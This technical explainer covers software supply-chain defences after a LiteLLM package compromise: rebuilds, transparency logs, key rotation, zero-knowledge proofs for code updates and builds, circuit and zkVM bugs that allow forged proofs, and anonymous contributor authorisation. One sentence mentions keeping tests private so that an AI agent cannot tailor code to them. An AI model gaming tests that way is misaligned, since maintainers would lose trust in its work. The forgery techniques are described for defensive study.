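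The people who rebuild must choose the source themselves. Someone who took the address from the altered October workflow would have built Berri-AI/litellm and could have obtained the same malicious wheel, whereas building from BerriAI/litellm would have produced a wheel with a different hash and without the three files.

Rebuilding can't expose a backdoor that a trusted contributor (attacker 5) hid in a reviewed commit, because every honest rebuild will include it. An infected compiler can also produce the same infected file on every machine that uses it. Independent builders can reduce this risk by using compilers from different sources, but they must then account for legitimate differences in the output. A zero-knowledge proof of the build could, in principle, spare users from repeating it.

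### Transparency logs and the people who watch them

The October attacker deleted the records of the malicious workflow runs within minutes of publishing. They couldn't have deleted an entry in Rekor, a log built as a Merkle tree with a root signed by its operator. The log also provides consistency proofs, because an inclusion proof doesn't show whether the operator has changed older entries since the last check.

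Suppose a log has four entries, A to D, and Carla has saved its root. The operator adds E and F, then computes the new root by hashing the old root together with the joint hash of E and F. The operator sends Carla that joint hash. She hashes her saved root together with it and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had replaced B in the meantime, the two wouldn't match. Logs of other sizes may need several hashes, but the number grows slowly, as it does for inclusion proofs.

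A dishonest operator could still show Carla one log and everyone else another, as a forge could with gittuf's log. Each log would pass its own consistency checks. People who watch the log can expose this by comparing the roots they receive. Alternatively, independent witnesses can sign each new root after checking that it extends the previous one, and users can reject any root without enough witness signatures.

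Nobody could check the whole log for malicious releases by hand, since Willison's attestation had an entry number of almost 149 million. A monitoring program has to search new entries for the project's workflow or signing key and compare each match with the releases the maintainers intended, which only the project can identify. An outsider who sees a new LiteLLM entry can confirm that the official workflow signed it, but can't tell whether an employee asked for the release.

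An alert could have saved time in October. The malicious package went online at about 4:40 in the morning in California, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 6. Removing the Docker images took longer because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A monitor would have helped only if its alert had woken someone who knew that no release was due and could stop it. A user who only checks that an entry exists can't tell whether anybody has looked at it.

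### What LiteLLM has changed since

LiteLLM first locked its public registries, removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it considered safe, and began revoking all its tokens. On 23 October it replaced the key that signed its Docker images. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only for images published before the attack. The cutoff is necessary because the old key also signed the malicious image, and that signature passes the same verification as the legitimate ones.

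Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing for its releases. The guide tells users to require the exact identity of the release workflow on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser. A looser pattern might accept another branch or workflow.

This change protects against someone who copies a stored signing key, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack by itself. The required identity specifies the release workflow, which the attacker edited, but not the source repository that the workflow downloads. If the attacker made the same change on main today, the malicious image would still have the expected identity.

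Users also have to turn the check on. LiteLLM describes a tool for Kubernetes that blocks images without an accepted signature. Google's Binary Authorization service can't check these keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud doesn't check them automatically when someone deploys an image. Organisations that still run older releases can set the Kubernetes tool to accept signatures made with a stored key as well. It then admits an image if either signature passes, so LiteLLM advises them to remove the key once they no longer need it.

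LiteLLM has also opened a private registry, where customers receive fixes for the most severe security holes before the public. LiteLLM says a public fix can show attackers how to exploit users who haven't updated. Some fixes from a recent review by the security company Trail of Bits will go there first. The delay gives customers time to update, but until LiteLLM publishes the source, outsiders can't rebuild those releases or compare them with the public repository.

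## How a zero-knowledge proof can vouch for a code change

Rebuilding a package requires its source, so outsiders can't rebuild the early security fixes in LiteLLM's private registry to check them. A company that withholds its source could, in principle, publish a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden fix changes only certain files. Anyone could then check the proof without seeing the fix.

### What a proof guarantees

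A proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who wants to check a claim about it. The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret data that makes it true. For example, the statement could be "I know a text whose SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba", with "hello" as the witness.

Takahashi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ZKFUZZ*, list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof system must have:

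- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover can't make the verifier accept a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.

Soundness protects users by stopping an attacker from proving that a forbidden change obeys the rules. Zero knowledge hides the secret, called the witness, to protect its owner. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compared 15 proof systems on a consumer computer and found that seven don't hide the witness.

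Many systems are also succinct, meaning the proof is short and quick to check even if the computation behind it was long.

### Turning a rule into equations

Before a proof system can handle a check written as an ordinary program, someone has to rewrite the check as a set of equations, called constraints, that use only addition and multiplication. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, typically about 250 bits long, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. The set of constraints is called a circuit.

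*Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (Coglio, McCarthy and Smith, 2023) describes a popular format in which each constraint contains only one multiplication of variables. The equation y = x⁴ therefore needs two constraints, z = x × x and y = z × z. The prover has to supply z as well as x, so the witness includes intermediate values.

Constraints can also express a decision. Suppose w should be 1 if u and v are equal, and 0 if they differ. Coglio and colleagues give two constraints for this:

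(u − v) × s = 1 − w

(u − v) × w = 0

The prover chooses the helper number s. If u equals v, the first constraint becomes 0 = 1 − w, so w must be 1. If they differ, the second constraint forces w to be 0, and the prover can satisfy the first by setting s to 1/(u − v).

Some operations that are trivial for a processor need many constraints. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) counts 289 for splitting one 256-bit number into bytes: 256 to ensure that each bit is 0 or 1, 32 to assemble the bits into bytes, and one to assemble the bytes into the number. SHA-256 repeatedly shifts and mixes bits, so proving it takes many constraints.

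### What the prover and the verifier do

The details differ between systems, but many follow these steps:

1. The prover runs the check and records all the intermediate values.
2. The prover encodes them as polynomials and sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each one. This is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it, and it has nothing to do with a commit in Git.
3. The verifier picks a random number, the challenge, and asks for the polynomials' values at that point.
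4. The prover sends the values, with evidence that they match the commitments.
5. The verifier checks that the values satisfy the equations.

Checking one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a billion, or 2³⁰, and the verifier chooses among 2²⁵⁰ numbers, a false claim passes the check with probability about 2⁻²²⁰.

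A project can't exchange challenges and responses with every user, so most provers use the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the challenge. A prover who changes a message to get a better challenge gets a new, equally unpredictable one. The project can then publish the proof as an ordinary file next to a release for anyone to check.

### Proving that an ordinary program ran

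Writing a circuit by hand for each rule is slow and invites mistakes. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, instead has one general circuit that describes a simple processor. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, explain how a zkVM works:

1. It runs the program and records the processor's state at each instruction in a table.
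2. It applies constraints that say how the rows must relate to each other. After an addition, for example, the target register must contain the sum modulo 2³².
3. It produces a proof that the table satisfies all the constraints.
4. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the table or running the program.

Ben could write a rule for the example project in a language such as Rust and revise it later without changing the circuit. The verifier must know which program ran. The zkVM RISC Zero identifies the program by a hash of its machine code.

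This convenience makes proving slower. In *Benchmarks Report*'s tests on an Apple M1 computer, Binius, which needs a circuit built for the task, proved the SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 0.1 seconds. The zkVMs Ligetron and Miden took about 50 and 350 times as long. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) points out that zkVMs aren't necessarily zero-knowledge, despite the name, so anyone with a secret to protect has to check.

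### An update to a private component

Imagine that a company sells its own version of the example project with a private set of test questions. If the questions became public, they could end up in a model's training data and make its scores meaningless. An outside auditor has examined this version and signed its hash. The company now replaces some questions and wants to show its customers that nothing else has changed. Its proof would consist of these parts:

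- **Public data:** the hash of the old version, H₁, the hash of the new version, H₂, and the rule that only files in the evaluation folder may change.
- **Witness:** the two complete file trees.
- **Statement:** "I know two file trees with the hashes H₁ and H₂ that differ only inside the evaluation folder."

The circuit first computes both hashes from the witness, so the company can't substitute other files. It then compares the two top-level directory listings. As in Git, each entry has a name and a hash that covers everything inside it.

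For each entry, let u be its name, written as a number, and let v be the name "evaluation", written the same way. The equality test above sets w to 1 for the evaluation folder and to 0 for everything else. If a is the entry's old hash and b its new one, one more constraint enforces the rule:

(1 − w) × (a − b) = 0

For the evaluation folder, 1 − w is 0, so the hashes may differ. For any other entry, 1 − w is 1, so they must be equal. The table shows this with small invented numbers, modulo 101, where v is 7:

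| Entry | u | s | w | Old hash a | New hash b | (1 − w) × (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluation | 7 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 58 | 0 |
| inference | 12 | 81 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| weights | 20 | 70 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

In the second row, u − v is 5, and 81 is 1/5 because 5 × 81 = 405, which is 1 modulo 101. If the company had also changed the inference library and its new hash were 45, the last column would contain −1, which is 100 modulo 101. The constraint would fail, and the company couldn't fix this by choosing another w, because the equality test allows only 0.

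A real circuit also has to compare each hash in two halves, because 256 bits don't fit below a 250-bit prime. It must check that the two listings have the same names and that the evaluation entry is still a folder.

The proof's value depends on whether the version behind H₁ was safe and how strict the rule is. If the auditor missed a backdoor in the old version, the new version has it too. The company could also put malicious code in the evaluation folder, since the rule allows any change there. Customers who receive only a compiled program need separate evidence that it was built from the files behind H₂.

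Publishing plain hashes can also leak information. A former employee who knows the rest of the component could guess a new test question, compute the resulting hash and see whether it equals H₂. Mixing a long random number into the hash turns it into a cryptographic commitment and prevents this.

### The cost of hashing two file trees

Suppose each tree is 2 MB. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes, so one tree has 32,768 blocks, ignoring padding. *NanoZK* (2026) gives a figure of about 25,000 constraints per block. One tree therefore needs about 820 million constraints, and both need 1.64 billion. Current implementations of Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs, support circuits of 10⁶ to 10⁸ constraints, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026). A single circuit for both trees would be about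 16 times the upper limit.

A zkVM can usually split a long run into pieces, prove each piece and combine the proofs. In July 2025 the blockchain project Starknet measured how long several systems took to prove a SHA-256 hash on a server with 24 processor cores and no graphics cards. Its largest input was 512 KB, an eighth of the two trees together. The last column multiplies the measured time by eight:

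| System | Measured for 512 KB | Estimate for both trees |
|---|---|---|
| S-two | 43 seconds | 6 minutes |
| SP1, with a special SHA-256 circuit | 234 seconds | 31 minutes |
| OpenVM, with a special SHA-256 circuit | 394 seconds | 52 minutes |
| SP1 | 514 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| OpenVM | 1,790 seconds | 4.0 hours |
| RISC Zero, with a special SHA-256 circuit | 2,825 seconds | 6.3 hours |
| RISC Zero | 4,673 seconds | 10.4 hours |

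The comparison favours S-two, which comes from Starknet's own developers, because the times for the other systems include combining the partial proofs into one. S-two also used 64 GB of memory for a 512 KB input, nearly twice as much as for 256 KB, so even one full tree would probably need more than the server's 184 GB.

Other hardware can be much faster. In *Unaligned Incentives*, a zkVM took 319 seconds to prove a run of 290 million processor cycles. By Starknet's counts, SP1 without its special circuit would need about 309 million cycles for both trees, which suggests a proving time of under six minutes at that speed. A company could wait that long, or even a few hours, before a monthly release, but waiting at every commit would be inconvenient.

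For this rule, however, the company can avoid nearly all the work. Each top-level listing already contains a hash of every folder, so the circuit only has to hash the two listings and compare their entries. A listing with ten entries is about 500 bytes, or nine blocks. Two of them need around 450,000 constraints, which any of these systems can handle. The shortcut doesn't work for a rule about what the files contain, such as a ban on a certain function call, because the circuit then has to process the contents.

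### When everyone can see the code

Ana's change is public, so anyone can find out which files it touches without a proof. Git can compare the two versions in a fraction of a second, and users who run the comparison themselves don't have to trust a complicated proof system. For quick checks like this on public code, a zero-knowledge proof adds computation and risk without giving users any new information.

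Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when part of the data is secret. The maintainers might keep some tests private so that a contributor, or an AI agent, can't tailor code to them. They could publish a cryptographic commitment to the tests before seeing the code, and later a proof that the code passes all of them. The commitment would prevent them from switching to easier tests after seeing the code. But outsiders still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good.

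Companies may also want to keep their list of components private. *zkSBOM* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check whether a product is affected by a known vulnerability without seeing the supplier's list. Its evaluation used more than 43,000 real lists. *VeriSBOM* (2026) lets a supplier prove more general claims about a private list, and the customer checks these claims against public records of packages.

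The secret can also be a way to attack public code. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool for proving that a program has a vulnerability without revealing how to exploit it. They used it on old versions of three real programs, including the version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw, which leaked private data from servers. In the example project, a researcher could prove to Ben that Ana's fix had opened a security hole, and Ben could delay the release before anyone published an exploit. The proof system they used is interactive, so the researcher would have to repeat the proof for each person.

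The same methods can hide who signed a change, and can support claims about a program's behaviour or a model's training.

Even when nothing needs to stay secret, a short proof could save users from repeating a long check, such as a test suite that runs for a day. If proving takes 10,000 times as long as running the check, the proof saves computing time overall only if it replaces more than 10,000 runs that users would otherwise have done. Most projects would use less computing time by having a few independent groups run the check and sign the result. A proof is worth considering when users don't trust any such group.

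### Proving a build instead of repeating it

A proof of a build shows that a particular compiler produced a file from particular source code. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) made such proofs by running ChibiCC, a small C compiler, inside RISC Zero. The verifier and the prover first agree on the compiler's hash. The prover then publishes the compiled output with a receipt, which contains the proof and the hash of the source. The verifier hashes the source independently, compares the result with the hash in the receipt and checks the proof.

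Ron and Monperrus tested 200 randomly generated programs and 52 source files from the cryptography libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. They also tried to cheat by changing the compiler, the source or the output, and by reusing a receipt for other source code. The verifier rejected every attempt. These were the median times for the random programs:

| Task | Median time |
|---|---|
| Compile normally | 0.009 seconds |
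| Compile and produce a proof | 79 seconds |
| Check the proof | 50 seconds |

Checking the proof took over 5,000 times as long as recompiling the program. Ron and Monperrus emphasise that checking is faster than proving, but a user with the source would compare the time to check with the time to recompile.

Much of the 50 seconds may be avoidable, because the time hardly varied with the size of the program, which suggests a fixed overhead. In Starknet's tests, RISC Zero's proofs took only about 0.02 seconds to check after RISC Zero had combined them into one. At that speed, a proof would save a lot of time for software that takes an hour to build. But someone would first have to make the proof, and at 10,000 times the normal build time, the proof for even a one-minute build would take about a week to make on similar hardware.

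The prototype also does much less than a real build. It compiles one file at a time into assembly code, while a release also requires linking the compiled files and packaging the result. It can't handle some common features of C, so Ron and Monperrus had to choose files it could compile.

Proofs have two advantages over rebuilding. Users don't need to recreate the build environment, so the build needn't be reproducible. The source can also stay private if the proof system hides the witness. The company in the example could prove that the compiled program it sends to customers comes from the files behind H₂. Ron and Monperrus say that for public source, the zero-knowledge property is unnecessary and only the short proof matters.

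Such a proof would have helped only some users against the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 release of October 2026, those who knew the hash of the right source, because the attacker could have made a valid proof that the package came from the lookalike repository. Like a rebuild with the same compiler, a proof can't expose a backdoor that is in the source or that the compiler inserts.

### A missing constraint

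These guarantees fail if the circuit doesn't fully express the rule. If the programmer in the worked example forgot the second line of the equality test, (u − v) × w = 0, the company could set s to 0 and w to 1 for the inference library. The remaining line, (u − v) × s = 1 − w, would still hold, and the circuit would treat the library as the evaluation folder. The company could then replace the library with malware and produce a valid proof that only test questions had changed.

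Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an honest prover still computes the right w. To find it, someone has to give w a wrong value and check whether the constraints accept it.

Takahashi and colleagues found a similar flaw in a published circuit for shifting a number one bit to the right, which halves it and drops any remainder. The circuit required the remainder, b = x − 2y, to be 0 or 1, where y is the result. For x = 7, the right answer is y = 3 with b = 1. But modulo 11, y = 9 with b = 0 also meets these requirements, because 7 − 18 = −11, which equals 0. The circuit did not restrict y to the normal range.

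Takahashi and colleagues built zkFuzz, a tool that tests for such flaws in circuits written in Circom, a language that lets programmers write the calculation and its constraints separately, so the two may not match. zkFuzz makes many altered copies of the calculation, runs them on chosen inputs and checks whether the constraints accept a wrong result. It keeps the copies that come closest to satisfying the constraints and combines them to make new ones.

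zkFuzz found 85 bugs in 452 real circuits, and 59 of them were previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 39 of the new bugs and fixed 14 when the paper came out. Eleven confirmed bugs were in zk-regex, a tool for proving that a hidden text has a certain form. With these bugs, a prover could claim to have a valid email address, for example, without having one.

A tool like this can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Coglio and colleagues instead use a theorem prover to show that a circuit accepts exactly the values that its specification allows. They found two bugs in an existing library of circuit parts this way. An expert still has to write the specification and do the proof.

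### Bugs in zkVMs

With a zkVM, Ben wouldn't have to write constraints, but he would rely on hundreds of thousands that other people wrote. Wen and colleagues tested six leading zkVMs with BEAK, a tool that looks for two kinds of bug. The first makes the zkVM crash or compute a wrong result for a valid program. BEAK detects this by comparing the zkVM's result with that of a trusted RISC-V emulator. In the second, the zkVM computes the right result, but its constraints would also accept a wrong one. BEAK looks for these bugs by altering values in the recorded table.

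OpenVM had a bug of this kind. It stored the number 4,095 in two parts, as 255 + 15 × 256. The second part should be below 16, but no constraint enforced this. A dishonest prover could replace 15 with 31 and make the program calculate with 8,191 instead.

A table can contain millions of values, so random alterations would almost never hit the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore listed 60 properties that every zkVM of this type must enforce. For example, a program must never be able to change the register x0 from zero. BEAK uses the list to choose test programs and the values to alter. It reports a loose constraint only after it has made a complete proof with the altered value and the zkVM's own verifier has accepted the proof.

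Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs and gave each tool five 24-hour runs on each zkVM. BEAK found 25 of the bugs, while Arguzz, the best earlier tool, found 5. BEAK also found 14 new bugs, all of which the developers have fixed. Three of these were the same mistake with register x0, made independently in Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero. Some of the new bugs only cause crashes, but others let a prover forge a proof.

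BEAK found no new bugs in SP1 or Jolt. For SP1, this is weak evidence of safety, because BEAK detected only two of its nine known bugs, compared with all seven of Jolt's. The 12 known bugs it missed overall involve several values that have to change together, or parts that only one zkVM has.

### A challenge that the prover knows too early

BEAK and zkFuzz test constraints on the assumption that the cryptography around them works. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, reports a flaw in that cryptography in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Because of the flaw, all six could accept a proof of a false statement.

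The flaw was in the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover must include every value that affects the verifier's check in the hash that produces the challenge. Each of the six systems left something out, such as the program's claimed output. In a simplified version, the verifier checks that

P × t + Q = 0

where t is the omitted value and the challenge determines P and Q. Since t doesn't affect the hash, a dishonest prover can compute the challenge first, work out P and Q, and then set t to −Q/P. The check succeeds although no honest run of the program would produce these values. The real equations are more complicated, but OtterSec could solve them too, and invited readers to use the flaw to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

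Each repair took a line or two of code. Four of the six teams fixed their system within a week of OtterSec's report, but Ceno's developers took about four months, until March 2026. OtterSec suggests several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Research papers often describe a live conversation and don't say what to hash. Large systems have several layers, and the programmers of each may assume another layer does the hashing. Developers also leave values out of the hash to save time. Binius64 and Expander were among the three fastest provers of SHA-256 in *Benchmarks Report*, so a project that chose a system for its speed could easily have picked one with this flaw.

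### The trusted setup

Groth16 and some other proof systems need public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Projects therefore hold a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness and then destroy their part. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) explains that the parameters are secure if at least one participant is honest and discards their secret.

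The ceremony has two phases. Many circuits can share the results of the first, but each circuit needs its own second phase. A project that wrote its update rule as a Groth16 circuit would have to repeat the second phase whenever it changed the rule.

According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, in early 2026, happened because the developers had skipped the second phase. A Groth16 proof consists of three points, A, B and C, on elliptic curves. The verifier computes a point X from the public data and checks that

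e(A, B) = e(α, β) × e(X, γ) × e(C, δ)

Here α, β, γ and δ are public points from the setup, and e is a pairing, a function that combines two points into one value. For any pairing, e(X, γ) × e(C, γ) = e(X + C, γ).

The setup software gives γ and δ the same placeholder value and relies on the second phase to change δ. If nobody runs that phase, the last two terms combine into e(X + C, γ). An attacker can set C to −X, which makes this term 1, and copy α and β from the public parameters as A and B. The equation then holds for any public data, and the attacker needs no witness. With this setup, the company in the example could forge a proof that any H₂ it chose was a permitted update.

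Both projects handled cryptocurrency. An attacker took all 2.9 ether held by Veil, a small privacy service, in one transaction. At Foom, a lottery, well-meaning hackers used the flaw to move about $1.4 million to safety before a thief could take it. zkSecurity had expected the first exploit to involve a subtle missing constraint. It now wants its auditors to review both a project's circuits and how the project deploys them.

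Proof systems that rely only on hash functions, including RISC Zero's basic proofs, don't need a secret setup, but their proofs are larger. In *Benchmarks Report*, RISC Zero's proofs were 218 KB, compared with about 1 KB for Groth16.

A forged proof passes the same checks as a genuine one, so once someone discovers a flaw in a proof system, users can no longer rely on the proofs it accepted before the repair. The company would have to prove the earlier updates again with the repaired software, which it could do only if it had kept its old file trees. Customers would also have to update their verifier, because the old version would still accept forged proofs.

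## Proving that an unnamed contributor is authorised

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide who made a change as well as the code in it. A contributor to the example project could prove that their key is on the project's list without revealing which key it is.

### Why a contributor might stay unnamed

Keyless signing puts the signer's email address in a public log. Sigstore warns that this includes the address behind a GitHub account, even if it isn't normally public. The security company Chainguard built a search page that finds log entries by email address and recognises signed Git commits. A search for the author's own address returned 742 entries. In October 2025, *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a searchable copy of the whole log, which makes it easier to collect addresses in bulk.

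Attackers study maintainers before they approach them. In March 2026, North Korean attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package, by deceiving its maintainer, Jason Saayman. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of LinkedIn posts. According to the post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers also used a Microsoft Teams meeting to deceive Saayman, and they gained access to his computer.

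Anonymous signatures probably wouldn't have protected Saayman, because anyone could see who ran the project. They are more useful in a project with hundreds of authorised people, where an attacker can't easily tell who approves what.

### One key among 1,024

Suppose the example project now has 1,024 authorised keys, and Carla wants to approve a commit anonymously. The project arranges the keys in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Carla then takes these steps:

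1. She signs the commit hash with her private key and keeps the signature secret.
2. She collects the ten hashes that link her public key to the root (1,024 is 2¹⁰).
3. She makes a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a public key under this root, and a signature by that key on this commit hash".
4. She publishes the proof, and anyone can check it against the root and the commit hash.

The signature is necessary because the keys are public, and without it anyone could prove that they know one of them. It also ties the proof to one commit, so nobody can reuse the proof for another.

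Carla has to hide the signature, because anyone who had it could try all 1,024 keys until one verified it. She also has to hide her route through the tree. At each level, her side's hash goes on the left or the right, and these ten choices give her key's position in binary. If her key is number 613, counting from 0, the choices give 1001100101.

The circuit therefore has to put the hashes in the right order without revealing it. Let a be the hash computed so far, b the next hash from the tree, and d a hidden number that must be 0 or 1. The circuit computes

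left = a + d × (b − a)

right = b + d × (a − b)

The circuit puts a on the left of the pair if d is 0 and on the right if d is 1. It then hashes the pair and moves up a level.

Each pair of hashes is 64 bytes, which takes two SHA-256 blocks with padding. At about 25,000 constraints per block, the ten levels need about 500,000 constraints, and the signature check needs more.

The proof hides Carla only among the people whose keys the rule allows. If hers is the only key that may approve changes to the weights, the proof identifies her.

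A commit contains an author and a committer, so someone who wants to contribute code anonymously must enter placeholder names for both and leave out the usual signature. The proof of authorisation has to be stored outside the commit because it refers to the finished commit's hash.

The forge can still see who pushed. In *Practical Privacy-Preserving Authentication for SSH*, Roy, Lyakhov and colleagues (2022) point out that developers who share a Git server over SSH can't be anonymous, because each login reveals which key they used. The researchers built a login method that works with existing SSH keys and reveals to the server only that the user holds one of the authorised keys. With 20 keys on the user's side and 100 on the server's, a login took 26.7 milliseconds and used 12 KB of data for the common elliptic-curve key types. A forge would have to install the method, and would still see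 the user's internet address.

### A tag that prevents double approval

If the project requires two approvals, Carla could make two proofs for the same commit, and nobody could tell that both were hers. A one-time tag prevents this. When Carla joins, her computer picks a random secret, k, and the project includes the hash of k in her entry in the tree. Each of her proofs must then come with a public tag:

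tag = hash of (k, commit hash)

The circuit checks that k matches her entry and that she computed the tag correctly. She can therefore produce only one tag for each commit. With invented four-character tags, three approvals of commit 2fa9 might look like this:

| Approval | Made by (hidden) | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carla | 83e1 | First approver |
| 2 | Carla | 83e1 | Rejected as a repeat |
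| 3 | Dev | 5b07 | Second approver |

For the next commit, Carla's tag might be c94a, and nobody without k could connect it to 83e1. The tag can't be a hash of her public key and the commit hash, because anyone could compute that for all 1,024 keys and see which one matched. A hash of her signature wouldn't work either, since she can make many valid ECDSA signatures on the same commit. A small code library, forgesworn's *ring-sig*, has a similar function that can detect when one key has signed twice in the same context.

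The tag counts keys, so a person with two keys on the list can still approve twice. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that a trusted authority issues to each person only once. The tag also creates a new risk for Carla, because someone who steals k can compute her tags for all past commits and find out which ones she approved.

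### Speranza

*Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that hides the identities of people who sign packages. Proposals to add Sigstore to the package registries for Ruby and Rust had stalled, partly because developers didn't want to publish their email addresses. The system keeps Sigstore's login but replaces the email address with a cryptographic commitment.

It uses Pedersen commitments, which are built from two public points, G and H, on an elliptic curve. To commit to an email address, written as a number x, a program picks a random number r and computes

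C = xG + rH

Because r is random, two commitments to the same address look unrelated. If Ben's project used Speranza, a release would work as follows:

1. When Ben registers the package, the registry publishes C₁ = xG + r₁H as the owner's entry. It keeps r₁ private.
2. For each release, Ben logs in to his email account and asks for a certificate for a new key. The certificate contains a fresh commitment, C₂ = xG + r₂H, in place of his address, and Ben receives r₂.
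3. Ben signs the package, logs in to the registry and receives r₁.
4. He publishes the package with the signature, the certificate and a proof that C₁ and C₂ contain the same address.
5. A user looks up C₁ and checks the certificate, the signature and the proof.

The proof is simple because the address cancels out when one commitment is subtracted from the other:

C₁ − C₂ = (r₁ − r₂)H

Ben proves that he knows the number in front of H without revealing it. If the addresses were different, a multiple of G would remain, and he couldn't express the result as a multiple of H alone. This assumes that nobody knows which multiple of G equals H, so someone trustworthy has to choose the points. The full proof also shows that Ben knows x.

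Merrill and colleagues tested the system on a desktop computer with a simulated registry of 3.2 million packages, more than npm had at the time. Signing took 404 microseconds and checking took 372. For a registry of 10 million packages, a user would download a proof of about 1.6 KiB to look up an owner's entry. Without a Merkle tree, the user would have to download the full list, which is about 300 MiB. Adding the commitments to Sigstore's certificate authority required 115 new lines of code and changes to five existing lines.

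Speranza hides a package owner's identity from the public, but the registry and the certificate authority still know it. Users can also see that the same unnamed owner signed several releases of a package, but they can't link that owner to other packages.

Hiding the address also makes one kind of attack harder to detect. An attacker who controlled the certificate authority and had taken over Ben's registry account could publish in his place. With ordinary Sigstore, Ben could find the false certificate by searching the log for his address, but Speranza's certificates contain random-looking commitments instead, so he couldn't recognise the false one.

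### Ring signatures from existing keys

A ring signature shows that someone in a group signed a message without showing who. According to *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures*, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman first described the idea in 2001. The signer can pick any group of people whose public keys are known, and the others don't have to cooperate or even know. Carla's proof, without the tag, works much the same way.

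GitHub publishes its users' SSH keys, so a developer can form a group from them. Hall-Andersen's *Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures* describes a tool that does this with all the key types GitHub supports. In its example, a member of the organisation behind WireGuard, a program for private network connections, signs on behalf of six people with nine keys between them. The signature file is 1,874 bytes. The tool is at an early stage and hasn't had a security audit. The research group 0xPARC gave its summer participants a similar first-week project, which was to write a Circom circuit for the RSA keys that GitHub accepts.

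Many ring signature schemes need direct access to the private key, which a security chip won't release. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021), in *ZKAttest*, solved this for ECDSA by letting the chip make an ordinary signature and then proving that the signature is valid. Multiplying ECDSA's usual equation, R = (z/s)G + (r/s)Q, by s/r and rearranging gives the public key Q in terms of the signature (r, s) and the message's hash z:

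Q = (s/r)R − (z/r)G

The signer publishes R, a random point that reveals nothing about the key. Since z and r are then public, everyone can compute (z/r)G. The signer hides s/r and Q in commitments and proves that the hidden values satisfy the equation. A second proof shows that Q is on the list.

The second proof can be short because it uses a method by Groth and Kohlweiss whose proofs grow with the logarithm of the list's length (Rebekah, 2022, *privacy without snarks*). AdamISZ (2022) estimated that ring signatures made with this method would be 1 to 2 KB for 256 to 1,024 keys.

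The equation doesn't work for Ed25519, a common type of SSH key, because its signatures involve a hash of the signer's public key. The proof would also have to cover that hash, which requires a general circuit like the one for Carla's proof.

### Few real users

No major AI repository is known to accept anonymous proofs of membership. Chainguard's *Introducing "Speranza"* described Speranza as undeployed research, and *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* named the cryptocurrency Monero as the only real use of ring signatures.

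The Linux kernel may be the first large software project to try something similar. Its developers currently need two colleagues to sign their PGP keys, and the record of who signed whose key is public. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes a plan to replace this with private credentials that developers issue to each other. Garg and Montgomery's *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph* gives the example of a developer who proves that two chains of acquaintances, each at most five steps long, lead to Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator. The proof hides the people in the chains because their names could help someone plan a social engineering attack.

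The system's developers aimed to have it ready for kernel maintainers to review on 8 October 2026. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a conference talk by Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), was due to present it the day before as ready for the kernel project to adopt. The project was still using PGP then.

### What a project gives up

Anonymity makes it harder to investigate a malicious commit. After the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor, developers could look up everything else the same account had contributed. If Ben found a backdoor in an anonymous commit, he might have to review every other anonymous commit, because he couldn't tell which ones came from the same key.

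He would also find it harder to revoke a stolen key. If Carla reports the theft, the project can remove her entry and publish a new root, and her key stops working for anyone who checks against that root. But if Ben notices only the malicious commit, he doesn't know which of the 1,024 keys to remove and may have to replace them all.

The victim is also less likely to notice the theft. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitor that alerts maintainers when someone uses their identity in Sigstore's log. The monitor can't do this if the log hides identities. One-time tags partly solve this problem, because Carla can compute her own tag for each new commit and check whether it appears on an approval she didn't give.

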